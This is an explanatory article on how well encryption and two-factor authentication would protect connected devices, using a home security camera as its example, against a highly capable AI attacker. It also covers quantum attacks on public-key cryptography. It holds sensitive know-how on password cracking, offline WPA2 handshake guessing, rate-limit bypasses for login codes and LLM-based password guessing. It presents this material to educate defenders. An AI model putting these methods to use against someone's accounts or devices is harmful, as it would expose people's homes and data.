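# Whether current encryption and two-factor authentication would protect connected devices against a highly capable AI attacker

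## What encryption and two-factor authentication protect in a connected device

A connected device is any product with a processor that communicates over a network. Examples include phones, routers, cars, door locks, baby monitors and some washing machines. Their makers protect them mainly with encryption and authentication. Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key. Authentication checks who or what is asking for access. Two-factor authentication requires a person logging in to give two different kinds of proof, usually a password and a code from a phone.

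How well encryption and two-factor authentication would protect a connected device against a highly capable AI attacker depends first on what each of them covers. Such an attacker is an AI system, or a person directing one, that is better than expert humans at finding software flaws, writing exploits (working methods of using those flaws) and deceiving people. A home security camera system includes most of the parts that matter. The camera connects by Wi-Fi to a router, and through it to a cloud service that stores the video. The owner logs in to an account with that service to watch the video in a phone app.

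### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. The standard cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, usually with a key of 128 or 256 bits. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 possible values. Cryptographers say a system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. Cameras often run AES in a mode called GCM, which also attaches an authentication tag to each piece of data. The tag is a short value computed from the key and the data, so it no longer matches if someone without the key alters the data. AES is fast enough for video, but both sides need the same key before they start, and a new camera shares no key with a distant server.

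Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving each party a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which anyone may see. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the most common modern kind, everyone agrees on a curve and a starting point G. The camera picks a secret number a and sends the point aG, which is G added to itself a times using the curve's own rule for addition. The server picks a secret number b and sends bG. Each side multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both get the same point, abG, and derive a symmetric key from it. An eavesdropper sees aG and bG but would have to work backwards to a or b. The two most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, were designed to make that step take about 2^128 operations. RSA, an older public-key method, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

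The same kind of key pair can produce a digital signature. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a value from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches that key and that message. A signature shows who approved the message and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not keep the message secret.

A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose key it is. A certificate is a small file that links a public key to a name, such as the internet address of the camera company's server, and is signed by a certificate authority. The camera already has the public keys of the authorities it trusts, so it can check the certificate even if it has never connected to the server before.

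Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages and most app traffic, combines all of these tools. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* defines the current version. A connection opens with an exchange of messages called the handshake. The camera sends a random value, a list of the ciphers it supports and a fresh public value such as aG. The server replies with its choice of cipher and its own value, bG. Both sides can now derive the same symmetric keys, and they encrypt everything that follows. The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake, made with the private key that matches the certificate. This signature ties the new keys to the company's server and rules out an impostor in the middle. Finally, each side sends a check value over the whole exchange to expose tampering, and the camera can start sending video.

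Rescorla requires these guarantees to hold even if the attacker has complete control of the network between the two sides. But TLS does not hide the length of the data, so a burst of traffic may still suggest that the camera has seen something move. TLS also leaves many choices to the device's maker. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, a 2025 study, found that the older TLS 1.2 was the most common version, used at least once by 62 devices, and that some manufacturers used their own encryption protocols.

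Both sides choose new secret numbers for each connection, so someone who steals the server's long-term private key next year cannot use it to read traffic recorded today. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. It does not protect against an attacker who can compute the secret number a from aG, because the recording includes aG.

### One clip from sensor to phone

A camera's processor compresses the picture from its sensor into video frames. At that point, any software with enough control of the camera can read the video. What happens next varies by product. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes the process for doorbells and cameras made by Ring, an Amazon company. Newer Ring models encrypt each frame with AES-128-GCM before it leaves the device and switch to a new content key every five minutes. The camera and the owner's phone derive these keys from a shared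 secret, so the keys do not have to travel with the video. Older models cannot do this, so Ring adds the new layer of encryption only when their video reaches its servers.

The camera sends the clip by radio to the router. Wi-Fi encryption protects this hop with keys that the camera and router set up, in most homes with the help of the Wi-Fi password. This stops a neighbour with an antenna from reading the clip, but not someone who controls the router, because the router removes the Wi-Fi encryption. TLS protects the clip from that person too, because the clip stays encrypted all the way from the camera to the company's server and the router cannot read it.

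TLS protects video only on its way to the server. Companies normally encrypt stored video as well, but a company that keeps the key can still view it, and so can anyone the company gives access. Before the new scheme, Ring encrypted video in transit and in storage, but its cloud services could access it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a May 2023 complaint that Ring had allowed employees and contractors to access customers' private videos.

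Ring is gradually introducing a new default that shortens the period in which this is possible. Its servers can obtain the content keys for 24 hours to run features such as video search, and Ring then deletes its copy. If the owner plays an older clip, the phone app supplies the key for that purpose. Ring keeps the underlying secrets in an enclave, an isolated computing environment that Ring's own operators cannot log in to. But the services that analyse the video run outside the enclave, where the clip is briefly readable. Ring is exploring whether to move those services into enclaves too. Owners can also choose end-to-end encryption, under which Ring never has the keys, but they lose video search and the ability to share a camera with another user.

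Apple's *HomeKit camera security* describes a different arrangement, in which the camera sends its clip over an encrypted local link to a home hub, an Apple device in the house. The hub decrypts the clip, looks for significant events, encrypts it again with a random AES-256 key and uploads it to Apple's servers, which cannot decrypt it. The analysis still needs a readable copy, but that copy is in the owner's home rather than in a data centre.

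When the owner opens a Ring clip, the phone derives the content key, checks the tag on each frame, decrypts the frame and displays it. Any malicious software that has taken control of the phone can then read the clip too.

Another key protects the camera's firmware, the built-in software that handles video frames before they are encrypted. A careful manufacturer signs every firmware update with a private key, and the camera uses the matching public key to reject updates that anyone else has made or altered. An attacker who got around this check could install firmware that copies frames straight from the sensor, and the encryption would not prevent this even if it worked as designed.

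| Key | Who has it | What it protects | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi keys | Camera and router | The radio link | At the router |
| TLS session keys | Camera and server, or app and server | Traffic across the internet | At the server |
| Content keys | Camera and owner's phone; in Ring's new default, also Ring for 24 hours | The video, both stored and on the move | Wherever someone decrypts the video to watch or analyse it |
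| Firmware signing key | Manufacturer; the camera has the public half | The camera's software against alteration | At flaws already present in the signed software |

### Who logs in, and to what

In a TLS connection, the server always proves its identity, but the client does not have to. The phone app can therefore confirm that it has reached the right company before the company knows anything about the person using the phone. The company then identifies that person through the login.

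People can prove their identity at login with something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. *Digital Identity Model*, part of the login guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, counts a login as multi-factor only if it uses more than one of these kinds of proof. A password and a PIN together are a single factor because the user knows both. A fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device.

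The second proof is most often a short code. The service can generate a random code and text it to the owner's phone. An authenticator app needs no text message because the app and the service share a secret key, and each computes the same code from that key and the current time. Some services also provide a list of recovery codes in case the owner loses the phone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies all of these as "something you have" and rates none of them as resistant to phishing, the use of a fake page or message to trick people into giving up their credentials. A passkey is a private key on the user's device that signs a login challenge for one website or app, so a fake site gets nothing it can use at the real one.

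After the owner logs in, the service gives the app a session token. The app sends this token with later requests so that the owner does not have to log in each time.

All of this protects the owner's cloud account. A camera cannot read a text message or scan a fingerprint, so it needs another way to prove its identity. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to individual people and do not explicitly address connected devices or logins between machines. A well-designed camera has its own key. In Apple's description of Matter, a common smart-home standard, an accessory generates a P-256 key pair and receives a certificate from the owner's Apple device when they are first paired. A PIN from the manufacturer protects that first contact, and device attestation checks that the accessory is genuine. From then on, the certificate identifies the accessory to the owner's devices.

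Other cameras have a local password, and anyone on the same network who knows it can open the settings or the video stream. The 2020 version of the European standard for consumer devices, reproduced in StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1 (2020-06)*, requires such passwords to be unique to each device or set by the user. A second factor on the cloud account does not stop an intruder from guessing a weak local password. Even a camera with a perfect key of its own will stream to an intruder who has logged in as its owner.

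Under Ring's new scheme, signing in to an account no longer opens encrypted video by itself, because the phone also needs the content keys. Ring wants customers to notice this as little as possible, so on an iPhone with Apple's password store switched on, the app fetches the key material in the background when the owner signs in. Someone who stole only the Ring password would not get the recordings, but they might if they also took over the owner's Apple account.

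### Breaks, implementation flaws and bypasses

An attacker can reach the clip in three quite different ways, and news reports about "broken encryption" often run them together.

A cryptographic break is a method that defeats a cipher or signature scheme as designed, faster than its designers intended. Suppose someone found a fast way to compute a from aG on the curve that the camera uses. An attacker who had recorded the camera's traffic could take aG from the handshake, compute the session keys and remove the TLS layer, even if the camera's code had no errors and its owner made no mistakes. The attacker would not need to break AES, because they would have its key. Ring's additional layer might not help, because it also distributes secrets by public-key methods, and Ring says it is still exploring post-quantum protection for that step. Such a break is now plausible. Matishak and Martin (2026),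 in *Feds*, reported a US government warning on 2 December about AI companies' discoveries affecting cryptography in use. From that warning, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that P-256 and Curve25519 are likely broken or weaker than experts thought.

An implementation flaw is an error in the code that carries out a sound design. For example, the camera's programmers might use TLS but forget to make the camera check the name on the server's certificate. An attacker on the network path could then present a certificate for another name, and the camera would encrypt the clip correctly but send it to the attacker, who could decrypt it.

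A bypass reaches the data or the device without breaking the cipher. According to the FTC, attackers tried well-known passwords and passwords from other companies' breaches against Ring accounts, and Ring did not introduce multi-factor authentication until 2019, after several such attacks in the previous two years. The attackers reached stored videos, live streams or account profiles of about 55,000 US customers, and some used the cameras' speakers to threaten and insult people in their homes. The encryption between camera, cloud and app did not fail, but it didn't protect the video from attackers who had logged in to a customer's account.

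Encryption that a manufacturer designs itself can be weak. *Spying on the Spy* (2023), a security analysis of hidden cameras, found flawed encryption in the cameras' peer-to-peer network, along with unencrypted traffic and passwords stored as plain text. Defeating a weak home-made cipher is strictly a cryptographic break, but it has no bearing on AES or on any other product.

An attack that uses a stolen private key is harder to classify. If an attacker impersonates the camera company's server with the server's real private key, every signature is valid and the camera can't detect how the attacker got the key. The classification depends on how they got it. Calculating the private key from the public key is a break. If the server's code exposed the key by picking predictable random numbers, the cause is an implementation flaw. If the attacker tricked an administrator into handing over a copy,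 it is a bypass.

*CVE-2025-1099* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an RSA private key embedded in the firmware of TP-Link's Tapo C500 camera. An attacker with physical access can extract the key and then impersonate the camera, decrypt its data or intercept its connections. This doesn't break RSA itself, because the attacker doesn't have to factor a large number. Extracting the key resembles theft, but it is better described as exploiting an implementation flaw, since it works only because the manufacturer left the key in the firmware. The camera needs corrected firmware and a new key, but it can keep using RSA.

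The labels matter mainly because they indicate how far the damage spreads and who can repair it. A break in P-256 would affect every product that relies on the curve, and fixing it would require a different algorithm. An implementation flaw affects the products that contain the faulty code, and their manufacturer can fix it if the products accept updates. A stolen password exposes one account, or several if the owner has reused it, and the owner can change it in a minute.

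### What the attacker has and lacks

The attacker is assumed to be more skilled than the best human specialists at mathematics, software and persuasion. It works fast and does not tire. It can run many copies of itself at once, each studying a different camera model or writing to a different owner, and it has the money to rent large amounts of computing power. It can record traffic and may control parts of the network, which TLS is meant to withstand.

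An AI attacker does not have unlimited computation. Copies of it can divide a search among themselves, but the total work stays the same unless somebody finds a better method. It also cannot physically touch the victim's camera, phone or router, and some defences depend on this. Ring, for instance, lets owners recover their keys from one of their own cameras over a short-range connection, which is meant to keep remote attackers out.

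Consumer devices are not generally designed to withstand a highly capable attacker. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the current version of the European standard, covers smart cameras and door locks but focuses on "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses" rather than prolonged or sophisticated attacks. Many products fall short of even that standard. Thom (2026), in *EN 303 645 is the baseline, not the finish line*, lists the shortcomings his security-testing firm finds most often when it assesses products along the lines of the standard, including insecure storage, insecure communications, default credentials and problems with software updates.

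The lack of physical access also limits an attacker less than it seems to, because the attacker can buy a camera identical to the victim's. In *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), the reverse engineer Simone Margaritelli used AI tools to help analyze the firmware of a camera that costs less than €20, and found hard-coded keys and memory errors. The news site CyberInsider reported that more than 25,000 of these cameras were exposed on the internet. A key in the firmware is normally the same in every unit that runs that firmware, so an attacker who extracts it from one camera may be able to use it against others without physical access to them.

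## How hard it is to guess a key, a password or a login code

An attacker who finds no key in a camera's firmware can still try to guess one. Brute force means trying possible keys, passwords or codes until one works. It always succeeds given enough time, and how long it takes depends on how many possibilities there are, how fast the attacker can test them and whether some are more likely than others.

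### Searching for a random key

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker can test 10^18 keys a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the fastest consumer graphics cards, computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, according to a test posted in *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090*, a 2025 thread on the forum of the password-guessing program Hashcat. A hash is a short scrambled value computed from some data, and computing one takes very roughly as much work as testing an AES key. So the attacker would need about 37 million of these cards.

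At 10^18 guesses per second, trying all 3.4 × 10^38 possible values of a 128-bit key would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds. That is about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about 5 × 10^12 years. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values, and trying them all at the same rate would take about 4 × 10^51 years.

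Faster computers would shorten these times, but an ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Counting through all 128-bit keys, with one bit erased per key, would use at least 270 billion kilowatt-hours. The blog post *brute force with landauer2* (2016) gives a similar figure of 211 billion, slightly less than 0.2% of the world's energy consumption in 2013.

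So the energy limit does not rule out counting to 2^128. But testing a key takes far more than one bit operation. If each test took 10,000, testing 2^128 keys would need at least as much energy as the world uses in about 20 years at the 2013 rate, and real chips use much more than the minimum.

Merely counting through every 256-bit key would take an unattainable amount of energy. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Bruce Schneier calculated that a typical supernova releases enough energy for an ideal computer close to absolute zero to run a 219-bit counter through all its values. A 256-bit counter has 2^37 times as many values, so it would need about 140 billion supernovae. Schneier concluded that no computer made of matter could try every 256-bit key. Ian, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, objected that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could use less energy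 than Schneier assumed. But a reversible computer would still have to work through the keys, and the search would take at least as long.

### What intelligence can and cannot speed up

If every value of a key is equally likely, a wrong guess rules out one key and reveals nothing about the others, so no order of guessing is better than counting up from zero. A highly capable AI attacker might design faster chips or find the money to rent more of them. But making a search that runs at 10^18 guesses a second a million times faster offsets only 20 bits, and trying every 128-bit key would still take about 11 million years. To finish within a year at the original speed, the attacker would have to remove about 43 of the 128 bits from the search.

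One way to do that is to find a mathematical regularity in the cipher that lets the attacker skip most of the keys. A P-256 private key is about 256 bits long, but the curve was designed to provide only 128 bits of security, because mathematicians already knew methods much faster than trying every key. For this reason, NIST rates algorithms by their bits of security instead of their key length. Later sections cover the weaknesses that AI has found in ciphers and Grover's algorithm, which would let a large quantum computer search with far fewer steps.

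The other way is to shorten the list of likely secrets. This doesn't work against a properly random key, but it works well against passwords, because people choose them in predictable ways. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) examined eight collections of leaked passwords. On average, more than half of the passwords had eight characters or fewer and nearly half ended in a digit. "123456" was among the most common passwords in almost every collection.

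Eight random characters from a standard keyboard allow about 6.6 × 10^15 combinations, or 53 bits. But the best guessing program in the MAYA tests found 49% of the passwords it was tested on, some of them twelve characters long, within 5 × 10^8 guesses. That is about 2^29 guesses, so nearly half of these passwords offered less than 29 bits of protection against that program.

### Guessing a Wi-Fi password from a recording

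An attacker can make billions of guesses only if nothing blocks them. In offline guessing, the attacker has data that confirms a correct guess and checks each one on their own computers. In online guessing, the attacker must submit each guess to a service or device, which can stop accepting guesses.

WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard still common in homes, lets an attacker guess passwords offline. When a camera joins the network, it and the router exchange random numbers and check values to prove that they both know the password. Anyone in radio range can record this handshake, though a remote attacker would need an accomplice or a hijacked device nearby. The attacker's computer then hashes a possible password with the network's name about 4,000 times and derives the keys that password would produce. If those keys reproduce the recorded check value, the guess was right.

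WPA2 repeats the hashing to slow attackers down. In the same Hashcat forum thread, an RTX 5090 computed about 70 billion single hashes per second of the kind WPA2 uses, but tested only 3.37 million WPA2 passwords per second. Another participant reported faster results after tuning the software, so this is a low estimate.

At that speed, the card can try all 100 million eight-digit passwords in 10^8 ÷ (3.37 × 10^6), or about 30 seconds. A century has fewer than 40,000 dates, so if the attacker suspects that the digits are a date of birth, the search takes about a hundredth of a second. Twelve random letters and digits allow 62^12, or about 3.2 × 10^21, combinations, which the card would need 30 million years to try. The times below are for trying every possibility, and the average search takes half as long.

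| Wi-Fi password | Possibilities | One card | One million cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight digits | 10^8 | 30 seconds | Almost instant |
| Eight random letters and digits | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2 years | 1 minute |
| Twelve random lower-case letters | 9.5 × 10^16 | 900 years | 8 hours |
| Twelve random letters and digits | 3.2 × 10^21 | 30 million years | 30 years |
| Twelve random keyboard characters | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5 billion years | 5,000 years |

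A million cards is a huge expense for cracking one household's Wi-Fi password, and the chips that run AI models would not obviously make the job easier. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reported that the RTX 5090, a gaming card, outperformed two data-centre chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, when the security company Specops tested them on five common hashing algorithms.

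WPA3 replaces WPA2's handshake with a method called Simultaneous Authentication of Equals. The camera and the router still prove that they know the password, but an eavesdropper can no longer test guesses against a recording of their messages. The attacker has to start a new exchange with the router for each guess, so fast graphics cards help little and even a fairly short password can be hard to guess.

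WPA3 does not always prevent offline guessing. Many routers accept both WPA2 and WPA3 with the same password, and when a device joins over WPA2, an eavesdropper can still record the handshake and test password guesses against it offline. WPA3 also commonly relies on the elliptic curve P-256, so a break in that curve could make offline guessing possible again.

### Guessing a six-digit login code

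An attacker who already has the password to a camera account may still need a six-digit code from the owner's authenticator app. There are only a million such codes, equivalent to 20 bits. The app produces a new one every 30 seconds, and services often accept the codes just before and after the current one in case the phone's clock is slightly wrong. With three valid codes at a time, each guess has a chance of 3 in 1,000,000. The chance of at least one success in n guesses is

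1 − (1 − 0.000003)^n

which reaches 50% at about 231,000 guesses. If the service sets no limit and answers 100 guesses a second, the attacker gets there in 39 minutes.

If the service allows five attempts an hour, the same number of guesses takes more than five years. The attacker's chance of success is 0.036% after a day and about 12% after a year. That is not negligible for a persistent attacker, so a service should also lock the account or warn its owner after repeated failures.

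Limiting guesses on each account does less to protect a company's customers as a group. Suppose an attacker has the passwords to 10,000 accounts and makes five guesses an hour at the login code for each. They can expect to get into three or four accounts on the first day. An AI attacker could easily manage that many logins at once, but so could a simple program. To stop the attack, the service has to detect the pattern of failed logins across accounts.

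Microsoft's login system once lacked an effective limit on guesses at login codes. *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass* (Hason, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Oasis guessed codes for accounts whose passwords they already had. Microsoft allowed ten failed attempts per login session, but the researchers could open new sessions rapidly and guess in many of them at once. Microsoft also accepted each code for about three minutes instead of 30 seconds. The researchers had a 3% chance of success in one three-minute period, which implies about 30,000 guesses, or 170 a second. After 24 such periods (about 70 minutes), the chance passed 50%. The account's owner received no warning.

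Microsoft acknowledged the problem in June 2024 and deployed a temporary fix in July and a permanent one in October. The new limit takes effect after a number of failed attempts and lasts about half a day. The attack did not need AI, and greater intelligence would not help an attacker guess codes on the corrected system, because the codes are effectively random and Microsoft's servers control how many guesses anyone can make.

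Not every service limits online guessing. *Pass2Edit* (Wang et al., 2023) cites a finding that 65% of top websites used measures such as rate limits or lockouts against it.

### Whether AI guesses passwords better than older tools

AI models guess human passwords better than older tools, but the improvement is moderate and depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. Hashcat, the tool they are usually compared with, takes a list of known passwords and applies hand-written rules, such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits. A language model learns such patterns from leaked passwords and generates new guesses one character at a time.

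In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small early language model, on passwords from the 2009 RockYou breach and tested it on 2.4 million others from the same breach. After 100,000 guesses, the password-cracking program Hashcat had found 0.092% of the passwords and the model 0.085%. After ten million, the model had found 5.66% and Hashcat 4.65%. After 100 million, the model had found 22.5%, but the study gives no Hashcat result for that many guesses. Without retraining, the model kept 79% of that 22.5% success rate on passwords leaked in 2020, which suggests that people's habits had not changed very much.

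MAYA, a broader comparison by Corrias and colleagues, tested six AI guessers and four older tools on eight collections of leaked passwords. FLA, a neural network design from 2016, performed best overall. PassGPT, a newer model based on the GPT-2 design, came second among the AI guessers, finding 37% of passwords, and the other four averaged between 9% and 15%. On two small collections, Hashcat beat every AI model except FLA. On the two hardest collections, a statistical method from 2009 that learns templates such as "letters, then digits" came within a few percentage points of FLA. Length was still a good defence, as FLA found 73% of passwords with four to seven characters but only 12% of those with eleven or twelve.

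Outside knowledge can help a password guesser as much as a sophisticated model. *KAPG* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a searchable list of popular words and current terms, such as "covid", to a simple program that predicts each character from the four before it. Across twelve leaked password collections, this combination roughly matched leading machine-learning guessers and clearly outperformed older statistical ones. *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing* (Mazin, Zorin and colleagues, 2026) used AI to improve the instructions given to a password-guessing model, which raised its success rate on a RockYou test set from 2.02% to 8.48% within 20,000 guesses. This result is not comparable with the PassGPT+ results because each team prepared its test set differently.

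In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three language models made-up personal profiles and found that none guessed even 1.5% of the passwords in ten tries, while an older statistical method guessed 31%. But the models were tiny and had not been trained on passwords, so the result is weak evidence about how well a highly capable AI attacker would do.

Guesses based on personal information are the greater danger to an individual, because they can succeed even when a service limits attempts. Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, trained models to use details about each victim and guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 tries. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, gave their model a password that the victim had used on another site. Within 100 tries, it guessed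 a different password of the same person's for 25% of ordinary users and 10% of security-conscious ones. For instance, it could learn that someone who used "Shark0301" might choose "Bear03" elsewhere. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 20% to 59% of users reuse the same password, in which case the first guess works.

At five attempts an hour, 100 guesses take 20 hours. In that time an attacker has a 0.03% chance of guessing a six-digit login code, but perhaps a one-in-four chance of guessing a password that resembles one already leaked. None of these studies used a frontier AI model to make the guesses, and such a model might do considerably better, especially if it first researched the victim online. Research and better modelling of human habits would not help it guess a long, random password generated by a password manager.

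## Quantum computers and the encryption designed to resist them

Guessing a random 128-bit key is impractical on any ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could calculate RSA and elliptic-curve private keys from their public keys instead of guessing them. Nobody has built such a machine, but browsers and messaging apps are already adopting post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to resist it.

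A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both, called a superposition. A register of n qubits can hold a superposition of all 2^n values, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the register returns only one of these values, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. Amplitudes can be positive or negative, so they can cancel or reinforce one another, and a useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement.

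### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Factoring a 2048-bit N with the best known method on ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm factors N by finding how often a sequence repeats.

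Take N = 35 and a starting number that shares no factor with it, such as 2. Keep doubling, and after each step keep only the remainder after division by 35:

2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 29, 23, 11, 22, 9, 18, 1

The sequence then starts again, so its period is 12. That makes 2^12 − 1 a multiple of 35. Because 12 is even, this number can be split in two:

2^12 − 1 = (2^6 − 1)(2^6 + 1) = 63 × 65

Neither 63 nor 65 is a multiple of 35, but their product is, so each must share a factor with 35. The largest factor 63 shares with 35 is 7, and the largest 65 shares with it is 5. If the period is odd, or one of the two numbers is a multiple of N, the attacker tries another starting number, and at least half of the choices work.

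An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for a 2048-bit N is usually astronomically long. A quantum computer finds it in four steps:

1. It prepares a superposition of many exponents x. For N = 35, the values from 0 to 2,047 are enough.
2. It computes the remainder of 2^x for all of them together and stores it in a second register. If a measurement of that register gives 8, the first register keeps only the exponents that produce 8, which are 3, 15, 27 and so on, 12 apart.
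3. It applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near multiples of 2,048 ÷ 12.
4. It measures the first register. A typical result is 853. An ordinary computer then finds that 853/2,048 is very close to 5/12, which reveals the period, 12.

Elliptic-curve cryptography yields to a version with two exponents. The attacker knows G and the camera's public value aG, and wants the secret number a. The quantum computer evaluates

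f(x, y) = xG + y(aG) = (x + ay)G

If x rises by a and y falls by 1, the result stays the same, so the function repeats in a pattern determined by the secret number a. After a Fourier transform on both registers, the machine measures two numbers, u and v, such that v and a × u leave the same remainder when divided by r, the number of points that G generates. For example, if r is 13, u is 3 and v is 2, then a must be 5, because 5 × 3 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 13.

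*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that a quantum algorithm can recover a P-256 private key. The algorithm succeeds with a probability of at least two thirds and uses about 2,330 error-corrected qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate is a basic operation that flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. Later designs need far fewer Toffoli gates.

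### Why AES remains usable

Nobody has found a repeating pattern in AES that Shor's algorithm could exploit. An attacker with a quantum computer could still use Grover's algorithm, a general method for searching through possibilities.

If there are a million possible keys, each starts with an amplitude of 1/1,000, so an immediate measurement would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. In each round, Grover's algorithm tests all the keys in superposition, flips the sign of the right key's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. Each of the early rounds raises the right key's amplitude by about 2/1,000. After about 785 rounds, it is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly returns the right key.

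In general, searching N keys takes about (π/4)√N rounds, which is roughly 2^64 for a 128-bit key. The speedup is only quadratic because each round adds a small amount to the correct key's amplitude, and the probability of measuring that key is the square of its amplitude. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better when the only way to learn about a key is to test it. Even a highly capable AI attacker would need to find a weakness in AES itself to beat this limit.

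Even 2^64 rounds are impractical because they have to run one after another, which would take about 460,000 years at one microsecond per round. Splitting the search among many machines helps less than it does with ordinary computers. If 10,000 quantum computers each search a different part of the key space, they finish only 100 times sooner. Finishing in ten years would take about two billion of them. Even one microsecond per round is very optimistic, since each round has to run AES on error-corrected hardware.

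Valsorda (2026) writes in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that a Grover search for a 128-bit key needs a circuit of about 2^106 gates if the computation can run for 2^64 logic steps in sequence. That many steps would take today's ordinary chips about a decade. He concludes that AES needs no change, even with 128-bit keys. A quantum attacker would therefore attack the public-key exchange instead.

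### How large a quantum computer would have to be

A physical qubit is a hardware component, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom. Good ones make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, and Shor's algorithm needs millions or billions of operations. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which can detect and correct errors. In the surface code, the best-understood method, a logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, where d sets the level of protection. With d = 25, that is 1,249 physical qubits. Adding more physical qubits reduces errors only if the hardware's error rate is below a threshold.

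In 2012, researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025, Gidney reduced it to under a million qubits running for less than a week. His design approximates the modular exponentiation in the factoring algorithm, which saves logical qubits, and packs idle logical qubits about three times as densely. The 2019 and 2025 estimates both assume a 0.1% error rate, one microsecond per error-correction cycle and a flat chip on which qubits interact only with their neighbours.

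The next large reduction relied on more demanding hardware. In February 2026, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) at the company Iceberg Quantum estimated in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could factor the same RSA key in about a month. They kept the error rate and cycle time of the earlier estimates but replaced the surface code with codes that store many logical qubits in one block, which requires connections between more distant qubits.

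Elliptic-curve keys are easier targets than RSA keys because they are much shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in 18 to 23 minutes. The Google-led team studied secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, which is the same size as P-256. One of their two designs uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 and 70 million. Half of the work depends only on G, the curve's fixed base point, so a machine could do it in advance and then need only 9 to 12 minutes after seeing a public key. The team assumed an error rate of 0.1% and connections only between neighbouring qubits, much like a larger version of Google's existing chips. They consider this more feasible than the Iceberg design, which needs each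 qubit to connect to ten others and lacks an efficient way to work out which errors have occurred.

Also in March, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, proposed using individual atoms, held and moved by lasers, as qubits. Moving the atoms allows distant qubits to interact, so error correction requires far fewer qubits. But breaking P-256 would take around ten days with about 26,000 atoms, and up to roughly three years with about 10,000. These estimates assume that each error-correction cycle takes one millisecond, but in a recent experiment on a smaller system it took several milliseconds.

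*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that about 23,000 "cat qubits" could factor a 2048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits that naturally resist accidental flips between 0 and 1, one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes they go about 100 years without such a flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If they went about an hour without one, the design would need about 45,000 qubits.

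| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Neighbouring connections, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer-range connections |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Neighbouring connections, fast control system |
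| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | P-256 | About 10,000 to 26,000 | About 10 days to nearly 3 years | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Almost no flips between 0 and 1 |

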